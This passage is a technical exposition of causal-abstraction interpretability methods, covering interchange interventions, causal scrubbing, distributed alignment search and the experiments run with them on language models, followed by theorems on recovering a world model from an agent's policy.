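The variables in a joint swap can also come from different sources. In the four-input circuit, a researcher can take B1 from one source and B2 from another. The predicted output is then the result of comparing the two copied values, whatever the base input was. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked a hand-built network this way on a version of the task that uses three shapes instead of 0 and 1. This version has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 single-source swaps for each variable and 531,441 two-source swaps, and the network passed them all. Each additional source multiplies the number of swaps by the number of inputs, so for most real tasks researchers can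 only run a sample.

### The first tests on trained networks

Interchange interventions on trained networks predate the score. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but without "not", the second sentence implies the first. Their high-level model uses one intermediate variable to record which of the two differing words, here "plants" and "flowers", is more general. The model then reverses the verdict if the sentences contain "not".

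They considered 36 locations in BERT, used random trials to pick the most promising one, and ran a swap there for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million in all. They then looked for groups of examples within which every swap succeeded. The largest had 98 members, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. They calculated that if swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸. Chance therefore does not explain the match, but even the largest group contained under 4% of all the examples. The search was incomplete, so larger groups may exist.

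Geiger, Lu and colleagues connected the method to the theory of causal abstraction the following year. They used harder sentence pairs, with several quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". A BERT model got 88% of these right, and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, got 46%. For each variable and each candidate location, they tested swaps on all 1 million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. They then recorded the largest group of examples that contained at least one impactful pair and in which every swap succeeded in both directions. They ran the same search on a BERT model with no training on the task. The trained BERT model had sizeable groups for almost every variable, and the BiLSTM's were much smaller.

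They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a variable's value from the activations. Probes could recover the relation between two phrases from nearly every location tested, while swaps succeeded at only a few. The network evidently carries much information that it doesn't use for the answer, just as the second circuit carries D1.

A group of inputs within which the high-level model matches the network on every swap may be a small and unusual part of the data. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) covers all the data, but doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few inputs or spread over most of them.

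### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also copies activations between runs, but it makes only swaps that should have no effect according to the hypothesis. To test B1, it would copy from a source whose first pair has the same relation as the base's first pair, and the network's performance should stay the same. The researcher doesn't have to run any swaps in the high-level model.

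Under this restriction, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters permits no swaps between different inputs, so causal scrubbing always accepts it, even though it explains nothing. Causal scrubbing also compares average performance before and after the swaps, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, whereas IIA checks each swap separately.

Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect. It treats each path from input to output as having its own copy of every component along it, so it can send two destinations values that the same component computed on different inputs. Ordinary interchange interventions give both destinations the same value. Some hypotheses therefore pass an IIA test but fail causal scrubbing, and others do the reverse. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, which makes the full procedure computationally intensive.

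### Sampling error and the search for failures

Researchers usually report IIA as a single number from a few thousand swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats that number as an estimate of an average over two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the swaps, which the researcher must state. Standard statistics can then bound the error. If the researcher fixes the number of independent swaps at 1,000 in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true IIA is within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one. Getting within one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

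*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* acknowledges that the 384 failed swaps on the multimodal model reused the same 16 pairs of problems, so they were not independent. At any one location, zero successes in 16 independent trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. Treating all 384 swaps as independent would wrongly lower that limit to below 1%.

The simple bound also fails if the researcher checks the score as results come in and stops when it looks good, because a fluctuating score will eventually look good by chance. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences. These are intervals updated as results arrive, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value, whatever the sample size. The simplest kind has a margin of plus or minus 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. Another kind adapts to how much the results vary and is much narrower when nearly every swap succeeds.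 For one simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits, the adaptive kind required 64 swaps to establish an IIA of at least 90%, while the simplest kind required 1,141.

Choosing the best of many candidates causes a similar problem, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. For the 36 locations in the first BERT study, this widens the fixed interval at 1,000 swaps from 4.3 to 6.0 points.

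A careful tester will also look for failures by running more swaps of the kinds that have already failed. The plain average accuracy is then too low, because the sample contains too many hard cases. To correct this, Asiaee weights each result by the swap's probability under the stated distribution, divided by the probability that the tester would choose it. If a kind of swap should make up 10% of the tests but makes up 40%, each result of that kind counts for a quarter. The tester also keeps drawing a fixed share of swaps from the stated distribution, which limits how large any weight can get.

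This makes searching for failures legitimate, but in Asiaee's experiments it didn't reduce the number of swaps needed. A sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 swaps to show that a poor abstraction scored below 70%, compared with 88 for plain random sampling. It needed 3,800 to show that a borderline abstraction scored at least 90%, compared with 1,217 for random sampling. With only five runs of each, the first difference could easily be due to chance.

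The choice of swaps can affect IIA far more than sampling error does. Asiaee tested a simplified digit network that merges a layer of 512 units into 256, using swaps that copied a random selection of the merged units. When each unit had a 10% chance of being copied, the IIA was 98.4%. When the chance was 50%, the IIA of the same abstraction was 55.9%. Both figures are correct, but they measure accuracy under different swaps, and a confidence interval around either one can't show which swaps a researcher should use.

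## Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention requires choosing which part of the network to swap. This was easy in the hand-built network, where two activations carried only B1, but it seldom is in trained networks. A language model may have 4,096 activations at each token position, far too many to test every group, and a high-level variable may not have a group to itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to search for a part that works among directions that can span many activations.

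### Swapping a neuron and swapping a direction

Each activation in a layer is the output of one neuron. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky and others argued that a network can represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in several patterns. In such a network, copying one neuron's activation would copy parts of several concepts and only part of the intended one.

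Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons, whose weights are the cosine and sine of 20°:

- H1 = 0.94 × (first input) − 0.34 × (second input)
- H2 = 0.34 × (first input) + 0.94 × (second input)

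The network answers "true" if H1 + H2 is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the answers are always right. Suppose a researcher proposes that H1 represents the first input and H2 the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to "true".

| Run | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 | Answer |
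|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Base after swapping H1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| Base after swapping Y1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Swapping H1 fails because H2 also carries part of the first input, and that part stays at its base value. Only one other swap fails out of all 32 (16 per neuron). With base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), swapping H2 should leave the answer at "true", but the sum is again 1.54.

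The last row uses new coordinates, which come from rotating the plane of H1 and H2 back by 20°:

- Y1 = 0.94 × H1 + 0.34 × H2
- Y2 = −0.34 × H1 + 0.94 × H2

The rotated coordinate Y1 always equals the first input, and Y2 equals the second. The base (0, 1) therefore has Y1 = 0 and Y2 = 1, and the source (1, 1) has Y1 = 1 and Y2 = 1. Copying Y1 from the source into the base gives the rotated coordinates (1, 1), and rotating back gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28. The swap changes both neurons by the right amounts, and all 32 swaps of this kind succeed.

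The rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. It doesn't alter the network and affects only which parts of the activations the experimenter can copy separately.

Researchers don't yet know how often individual neurons fail as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward blocks give descriptions as sparse as those from features trained for this purpose. DAS doesn't assume that neurons fail, since if a variable has its own neurons, the right rotation leaves those neurons unchanged.

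### The algorithm

In the two-neuron example we could work out the rotation from the weights. In a larger network DAS learns it, using the high-level model's predictions as the target:

1. Choose a high-level variable, a layer, a token position and a subspace size k.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R, with one row and one column for each activation at that location.
3. Draw a base input b and a source input s. Make the swap in the high-level model and record its output, H(b, s).
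4. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation vector by R to rotate it.
5. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
6. Multiply by the inverse of R to rotate back, and let the later layers compute an output from the result.
7. Measure the cross-entropy between that output and H(b, s), and adjust R slightly to reduce it. Repeat from step 3 with new pairs.

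An orthogonal matrix rotates vectors, sometimes with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. Its inverse always exists, so if the experimenter skipped step 5, the network would compute exactly what it did before.

Steps 4 to 6 also fit into one formula. Let h_b and h_s be the base and source activation vectors, and let Q be a matrix whose k columns are the directions to be swapped, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The new activation vector is

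h = h_b + Q(Qᵀh_s − Qᵀh_b)

Here Qᵀh_s and Qᵀh_b are the coordinates of the source and the base along those directions. In the example, Q is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). The source's coordinate is 1 and the base's is 0, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base's vector (−0.34, 0.94), which gives (0.60, 1.28) as before.

For each pair, the cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer H(b, s) after the swap. It is 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 2.30 if p is 0.1. DAS minimizes the average cross-entropy over the training pairs. It can't follow the gradient of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because a small change in R usually doesn't change any of the network's answers, so IIA stays the same.

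To align several variables at once, the experimenter assigns each variable a separate block of rotated coordinates and copies each block's values from its own source input. The coordinates outside these blocks keep their values from the base input.

### What DAS learns and what the researcher sets

DAS trains only R, keeping the network's weights and the high-level model frozen. In 2021, Geiger, Wu and colleagues had used the same kind of target to change a network's weights until it fitted a hypothesis. DAS instead looks for a place in the existing network where the hypothesis already fits.

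Rotating the k swapped directions in R among themselves doesn't affect the swap, so DAS identifies only the k-dimensional subspace they span, and the individual directions have no special meaning.

The researcher chooses everything else, including the hypothesis, the layer and position, k, and the kinds of input pairs. The hypothesis can come from another method. For example, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) takes its variables from a surrogate analysis, then uses DAS to test whether language models represent and use those variables.

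Because DAS trains R to pass the swap test, a high score on the training pairs is partly a product of the search. A fair test uses pairs that were not used in the search. A researcher who also compares several layers or values of k needs three sets of pairs: one to learn each subspace, one to choose among them and one to score the chosen one. Pairs drawn from the same templates as the training pairs are still a mild test. Pairs with new wordings or new input values are more demanding, because a subspace that depends on details of the training inputs will fail on them.

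### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to the four-input matching task, using random vectors as the objects to compare. They trained feed-forward networks with three hidden layers to perfect accuracy on unseen objects, then tested three high-level models that all solve the task. The first computes whether each pair matches, then combines the two results. The second computes only the first pair's relation as an intermediate variable. The third stores only which object came first and does all the comparison in the final step.

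The DAS scores below are the best over the network and subspace sizes they tried.

| High-level model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs' relations | 100% | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| First pair's relation | 99% | 65% | 50% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 55% | 52% | 50% |

The first two models are compatible, since removing one variable from the first gives the second. We would expect the fall after layer 1 if the network combines the two relations early. Once a layer holds only the final answer, it has no separate relation to swap, and swapping the answer instead matches the prediction about half the time.

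In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 88% with one direction per relation, 97% with two and 100% with eight. Using eight directions per relation divides the entire layer between the two variables. All these scores are the best of three runs on training pairs, although the experimenters had set aside 19,200 test pairs alongside the 640,000 for training.

The comparison with neurons understates how well groups of neurons can score, because the search considered only neighbors in the layer's arbitrary order. It would have missed a variable carried by, say, the second and eleventh neurons. When the experimenters instead took the neuron-aligned matrix closest to the learned rotation, the score for both relations rose from 60% to 73%.

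Their other experiment again used BERT and the sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "plants" and "flowers". The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain "not" and another for whether the first word implies the second. The experimenters looked only at the token used for BERT's classification, which has 768 activations per layer. With 256 directions for each variable, the IIA was 67% at layer 7, 100% at layer 9 and 86% at layer 11. The nearest neuron-aligned alternative scored 51% at each layer.

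Geiger and colleagues then looked inside the subspaces by learning a second rotation within the first. In BERT, the subspace for "the first word implies the second" broke down almost perfectly into parts that identify the two words, with an IIA of 98%. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so a perfect score for the relation didn't show that BERT had already computed it at that point. They describe the subspace as a data structure holding two words. In the matching task, the same test for the first object's identity scored 51%, which is chance, so that network seems to have stored the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

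### Boundless DAS and Alpaca's price comparison

Choosing the subspace size k by trial and error is slow because each value needs its own training run, and a layer with 1,024 activations allows 1,024 values. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation.

It does so by making the swap gradual at first. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and its new value is *w* times the source's value plus (1 − *w*) times the base's. The weights fall from 1 to 0 around a learned boundary, and a lower temperature makes the drop steeper. If the boundary is at coordinate 300 and the temperature is 10, coordinate 290 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 310 has a weight of 0.27. At a temperature of 1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. The temperature is lowered step by step during training, and for the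 final test the experimenters round every weight to 0 or 1, which makes the intervention an ordinary swap.

They applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly without any special training for the task. The experimenters compared four procedures, each of which would answer every question correctly:

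| High-level model | What the experimenters swap | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, as one variable | 72% | about 60% |

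The two boundary models scored 36 to 40 percentage points above their random-rotation baselines, while the other two scored only 10 to 12 points above theirs. A score of 90% is possible even though Alpaca is right only 85% of the time, because a swap sometimes replaces a faulty internal value with a better one.

The high scores for the boundary models also clustered around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and later at the final token, just before Alpaca answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca makes the comparisons soon after reading the price and then copies the results to where they are used. Where an alignment succeeded, each variable took up 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. A yes-or-no value could in principle fit in one dimension, so fewer dimensions than training settled on might also work.

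The subspaces also worked when the task changed. The experimenters learned an alignment with the limits fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The best IIA was 94% on the first pair of limits and 95% on the second. It was 83% when they put irrelevant text before the instructions, and also 83% when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". IIA was still 71% on 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, so Alpaca probably follows much the same procedure there and narrowly misses the right answer. These tests are stronger evidence than the main score, because we would not expect a subspace that merely pushed the output toward "yes" or "no" to keep working after the wording changed.

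### DAS against other kinds of features

DAS needs a hypothesis before training. Other methods break activations into features without a hypothesis, and the researcher then looks for the variable among those features. The best-known of these methods are sparse autoencoders, which re-express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches by IIA on several tasks and language models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

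To make the comparison fair to the ready-made features, they trained a mask that selects those whose swaps best match the high-level model. They did this for sparse autoencoder features, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and individual neurons. They also swapped the whole activation vector. The table gives the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

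| Features swapped | Position of the correct choice (Gemma-2) | Continent of a city (Gemma-2) | Carried 1 in addition (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77% (93%) | 75% (85%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 63% (84%) | 66% (71%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected principal components | 52% (81%) | 63% (70%) | 37% (56%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51% (65%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
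| Whole vector | 44% (77%) | 48% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

The first column concerns multiple-choice questions. The high-level model computes the position of the correct choice, then looks up the letter at that position. The experimenters paired questions whose choices were labeled with different letters. If the correct choice is second in the base and fourth in the source, swapping the position should produce the base question's fourth letter, whereas swapping the answer should produce the source's correct letter. A subspace that scores well on the position swap must therefore encode the position separately from the letter.

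DAS usually scored highest, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because it is the only method that fits its features to the hypothesis. That doesn't mean its features are better for a researcher who has no hypothesis yet. More surprisingly, autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. Selected neurons beat DAS in a few cases when only the best layer counted. In Gemma-2, for example, they scored 99% for the answer to multiple-choice questions about colors, compared with 97% for DAS.

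No method successfully located the carried 1. In one swap, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the network stores the carry, replacing the base's value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. Scores were at chance for Gemma-2 and only slightly better for Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry at all, or may represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate.

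A later attempt to locate a carry was no more successful. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied Boundless DAS to two versions of a language model adding four-digit numbers. The learned subspaces took up about 52% of the available dimensions, yet swapping their values produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% of held-out problems for one version and 12.5% for the other.

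Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that adding non-linear functions to DAS raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70% in Llama-3.1, but the one such method tested on the carry brought no gain. They warn that non-linear maps may be expressive enough to compute the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

### Finding the right place at lower cost

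Boundless DAS removes the search over k but not the search over locations. When researchers don't know where a variable is located, they usually train a separate alignment at every candidate location. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does this at each layer and each position in its sentence templates, with k = 1 to keep the subspaces small.

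*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows the search by comparing effects. For many pairs of inputs, the method swaps each high-level variable and records how the high-level model's output changes. It also swaps each candidate part of the network and records how the network's output changes. If a layer holds the variable, swapping the layer should change the output on the same pairs and in the same way as swapping the variable. The method then uses optimal transport to match all variables with all candidate parts together, minimizing the total squared distance between matched records. This needs no gradient descent. The researcher can swap the best-matching parts directly or train DAS only in the layer that PLOT selects.

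On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2, which has 26 layers, the savings were large:

| Method | Average IIA on held-out pairs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 89.6% | 510 minutes |
| DAS in the layers PLOT selects | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| PLOT alone, with principal components | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
| Selected principal components | 85.7% | 15 minutes |

PLOT therefore made DAS about 20 times faster and lowered its accuracy by two percentage points, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. Using PLOT alone is harder to justify here, because selecting principal components with a mask was almost as accurate and over four times as fast. In a small recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers, DAS guided by PLOT matched full DAS's accuracy of 99.1% in less than a third of the time. The variables in that test were the carries, so DAS can find carries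 in a network that uses them.

Chang and colleagues also revisited the matching task with a new network of 16 neurons per layer. PLOT chose freely among individual neurons and adjusted how strongly to change each. It reached 99.3% in 4 seconds, compared with 99.7% in 184 seconds for DAS. The low score for groups of neurons in the 2023 experiments may therefore be due more to the restricted search than to the neurons themselves.

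### How Llama adds six months to August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research found that the model represents months as points on a circle, which suggests that it might count around the circle to reach February. But it could also get the same answer by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and converting the result, 14, into February.

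The experimenters trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, looking for the starting value, the number to add and the result at the final token of the prompt. For example, they swapped the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and checked whether the model answered December. Subspaces of at most 16 dimensions were enough. In the three cyclic tasks, both inputs scored above 95% just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Immediately after it, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the result became available instead. Because the experimenters chose the subspace size by its test score, the exact percentages may be slightly too high, but this can't explain the 80-point drop.

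The pattern was nearly identical in all four tasks, which suggested a shared mechanism. To test this, the experimenters copied the result from a question about months into an addition problem. If the sum in the month question was 14 and the copied result encoded only the answer, February, the model would not be expected to output 14. In over 60% of swaps, the model gave the month question's sum or that sum plus 100, and never a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although both mean March. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, tended to produce February.

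The same swaps also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying its internal result into an addition problem revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly (10 + 20 = 30 in this example) but then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that write to the DAS subspace for the result of addition. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of those in its feed-forward block, write to it strongly. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the block left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that work like clocks with different numbers of hours, including 2, 5, 10 and 100. For a sum of 14, the ten-hour clock points to 4, and the two-hour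 clock points to 0 because 14 is even.

These findings cover one model and only questions that involve adding, and the experimenters didn't study how the model converts the sum into a month. But the findings may explain why no method found a convincing carry in Llama-3.1. A ten-hour clock gives the last digit of a sum directly, and a hundred-hour clock gives any sum below 100 in full, so a network that adds this way may never need to carry a 1.

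## Recovering a world model from an agent's policy

When the network is an agent, a world model calculated from its choices can provide the hypothesis that distributed alignment search needs. Richens and colleagues proved that a competent agent's policy determines such a model, and their proof also gives a method for finding it. An observer offers the agent a series of goals with two alternatives each, notes which alternative it chooses, and calculates a probability from the point at which the choice changes.

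### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The next state is random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent can get from any state to any other. It sees the current state and never randomizes its actions.

We write P for the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. For the maintenance robot, P might be the 0.3 probability that a repair attempt gets a jammed machine running. We have to assume that the machine eventually jams again, so that the robot can always make another attempt.

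The simplest goals specify a state or action and whether it must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these sub-goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For example, "Go to the jammed machine and attempt a repair, then have it running at the next step" has a depth of 2. If a goal allows alternative sequences, completing any one of them counts as success, and the goal's depth is that of the longest sequence.

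The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard on every goal up to some depth n. It makes no assumption about the agent's architecture, its training or the rationality of its preferences.

### How a choice reveals a probability

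To find the success rate of repairs, an observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left now, then attempt 10 repairs, of which at most k succeed.
- Turn right now, then attempt 10 repairs, of which more than k succeed.

The first turn only commits the robot to one alternative. There is no deadline, and the robot can always get back to a jammed machine, so its chance of achieving either alternative depends only on the success rate of repairs. With a rate of 0.3, the binomial distribution gives these chances:

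| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first turn | Turns allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | right | right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right | either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left | either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left | left |

As k rises, a perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 3. It would switch there for any success rate between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the observer can infer that the rate lies in that range and estimate it as 0.3 by dividing 3 by the 10 attempts. With 100 attempts, a switch at k = 30 would narrow the range to about 0.296–0.306. The observer doesn't have to wait for the repairs, only to know which way the robot would turn first.

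An imperfect agent can choose the less likely alternative if it is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. When δ is 0.5, the robot may switch as early as k = 2, because 38% is more than half of 62%, or as late as k = 4. The estimate could then be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole world model. Although the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, the proof uses only about n goals for each probability.

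### The error bound

If P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the goal's depth, not the number of attempts. Each attempt adds two sub-goals: one for reaching the state and acting, and one for the outcome. The first turn adds one more, so a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.10. If δ is 0.5, it rises to √(0.5/25) ≈ 0.14.

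Halving the error takes about four times the depth. But for any δ below 1, enough depth makes the bound as small as we like. We could still estimate a probability of 0.5 to within 0.10 from an agent that succeeded only 1% as often as the best policy, if it maintained that ratio to a depth of 5,001. The bound is loose for very good agents. Richens and colleagues show that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and one proportional to 1/n.

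Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, then even for a perfect agent the error bound at a depth of 51 is 0.02, twice the probability. The chance of no successes in 25 attempts is 78%, so a perfect agent prefers "no successes" to "at least one", which makes the estimate 0. An agent can therefore be excellent at goals of this depth without learning that the event is possible.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

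Richens and colleagues also proved that we can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from an agent that is optimal only at myopic goals, which it must achieve at the next step. Suppose the robot must have the machine running at the next step, and it attempts a repair instead of pressing the restart button. This shows that the repair is at least as likely to work as pressing the button. But the robot would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8.

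The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so any set of myopic choices is optimal, whether the probability in question is 0, 1 or anything in between. A myopic goal only makes the agent compare one unknown probability with another. Repeated attempts let the observer compare the probability with known thresholds, one for each value of k.

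### A test on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, built a model from what it saw, and then planned with that model. The researchers trained 10 agents for each amount of experience. The recovery method had access only to the agents' policies.

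It used a simpler kind of goal, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, the robot might choose between one successful repair, which has a 30% chance, and several failed repairs in a row. Three failures in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance, so a perfect agent switches from the failures to the success when the run reaches four. From that switch, we can infer that the success rate is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

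The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The average error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), like the bound, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%. Asking the same agent about goals of depth 600 instead of 50 hardly changed the error, but giving it more experience cut the error sharply.

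The remaining error probably came mostly from the agents' own models. An agent that took 10,000 steps saw each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives a typical error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the bottom row.

At every level of experience and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. Their worst-case δ was therefore 1, which makes the bound infinite, but the method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate over the test goals. This version guarantees a low average error, but part of its bound is proportional to the average failure rate and doesn't shrink with depth. The experiment is weaker evidence about agents trained without an explicit model, because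 all its agents had one.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against expecting a uniform failure rate. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent that considers only its goal and the current state will miss the standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify transitions one at a time. Their test goals offer a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. The second is more likely when P is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the thresholds are evenly spaced. For certified transitions with n = 100, their error bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem.

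In a 625-cell maze, the agent found near-optimal routes when a key and a door were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification. Certification needs the true probability of a transition or a good estimate of it, so it can confirm that an agent is right about the transition but can't replace measuring it.

### The true environment or the agent's own model

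The theorem bounds the distance between the recovered probabilities and the true ones because it assumes the agent is competent in the true environment. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent's policy instead achieves goals nearly as often as possible according to the agent's own model, the same procedure recovers that subjective model, with the same error bound.

If a new tool raises the success rate of repairs to 0.9 but the robot goes on planning with 0.3, it will still switch at k = 3, and the observer will still calculate 0.3. At k = 3 the robot bets on at most three successes in 10 attempts, which now has a chance of less than 1 in 100,000. The robot is no longer competent in the true environment, so the original theorem doesn't apply. The 0.3 now describes only the robot's model, and an observer who wrongly assumed that the robot was competent would take it for the true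 rate.

The policy alone can't show which assumption is right. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy does well. Planning mistakes are another difficulty, because a robot that had learned the new rate but miscalculated its chances might make the same choices as one that had never learned it. In the subjective version, δ allows for some imperfect planning, but an agent that plans badly enough may know more about its environment than the method can recover.

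The subjective version also assumes that the agent has a model, which the original version doesn't. In this respect it resembles older results called representation theorems. The best known, by the statistician Leonard Savage, shows that if an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the agent behaves as if it had particular beliefs and a particular utility function, and chose whatever maximized expected utility. The theorem doesn't require the beliefs to be true or the agent to have learned anything. An agent can act at random without learning a world model, yet Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function even to a random policy. If the agent is indifferent to every outcome, for instance, every action maximizes expected utility.

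The subjective version needs weaker assumptions than Savage's theorem. It uses only the action the agent chooses, not a ranking of all actions, and allows the agent to be somewhat inconsistent with its own model.

Recovering the model does require the agent's choices over a wide range of goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an observer who sees only an agent's decisions and their results in one environment. They assume that the agent plans with a causal model and is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the disease. They construct two causal models that agree on everything the observer could see but differ for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed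 level. In one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose for them.

### Agents that randomize or can't see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes two of the original assumptions. If the agent randomizes, the observer looks for the value of k at which turning left becomes more likely than turning right. This works only if δ is below 0.5, because an agent that always chooses between the two alternatives by coin toss picks the better one half the time. Its failure rate on these goals therefore never exceeds 0.5, yet the observer learns nothing from its choices.

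The bound is also looser. For m attempts and L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), it is

√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m

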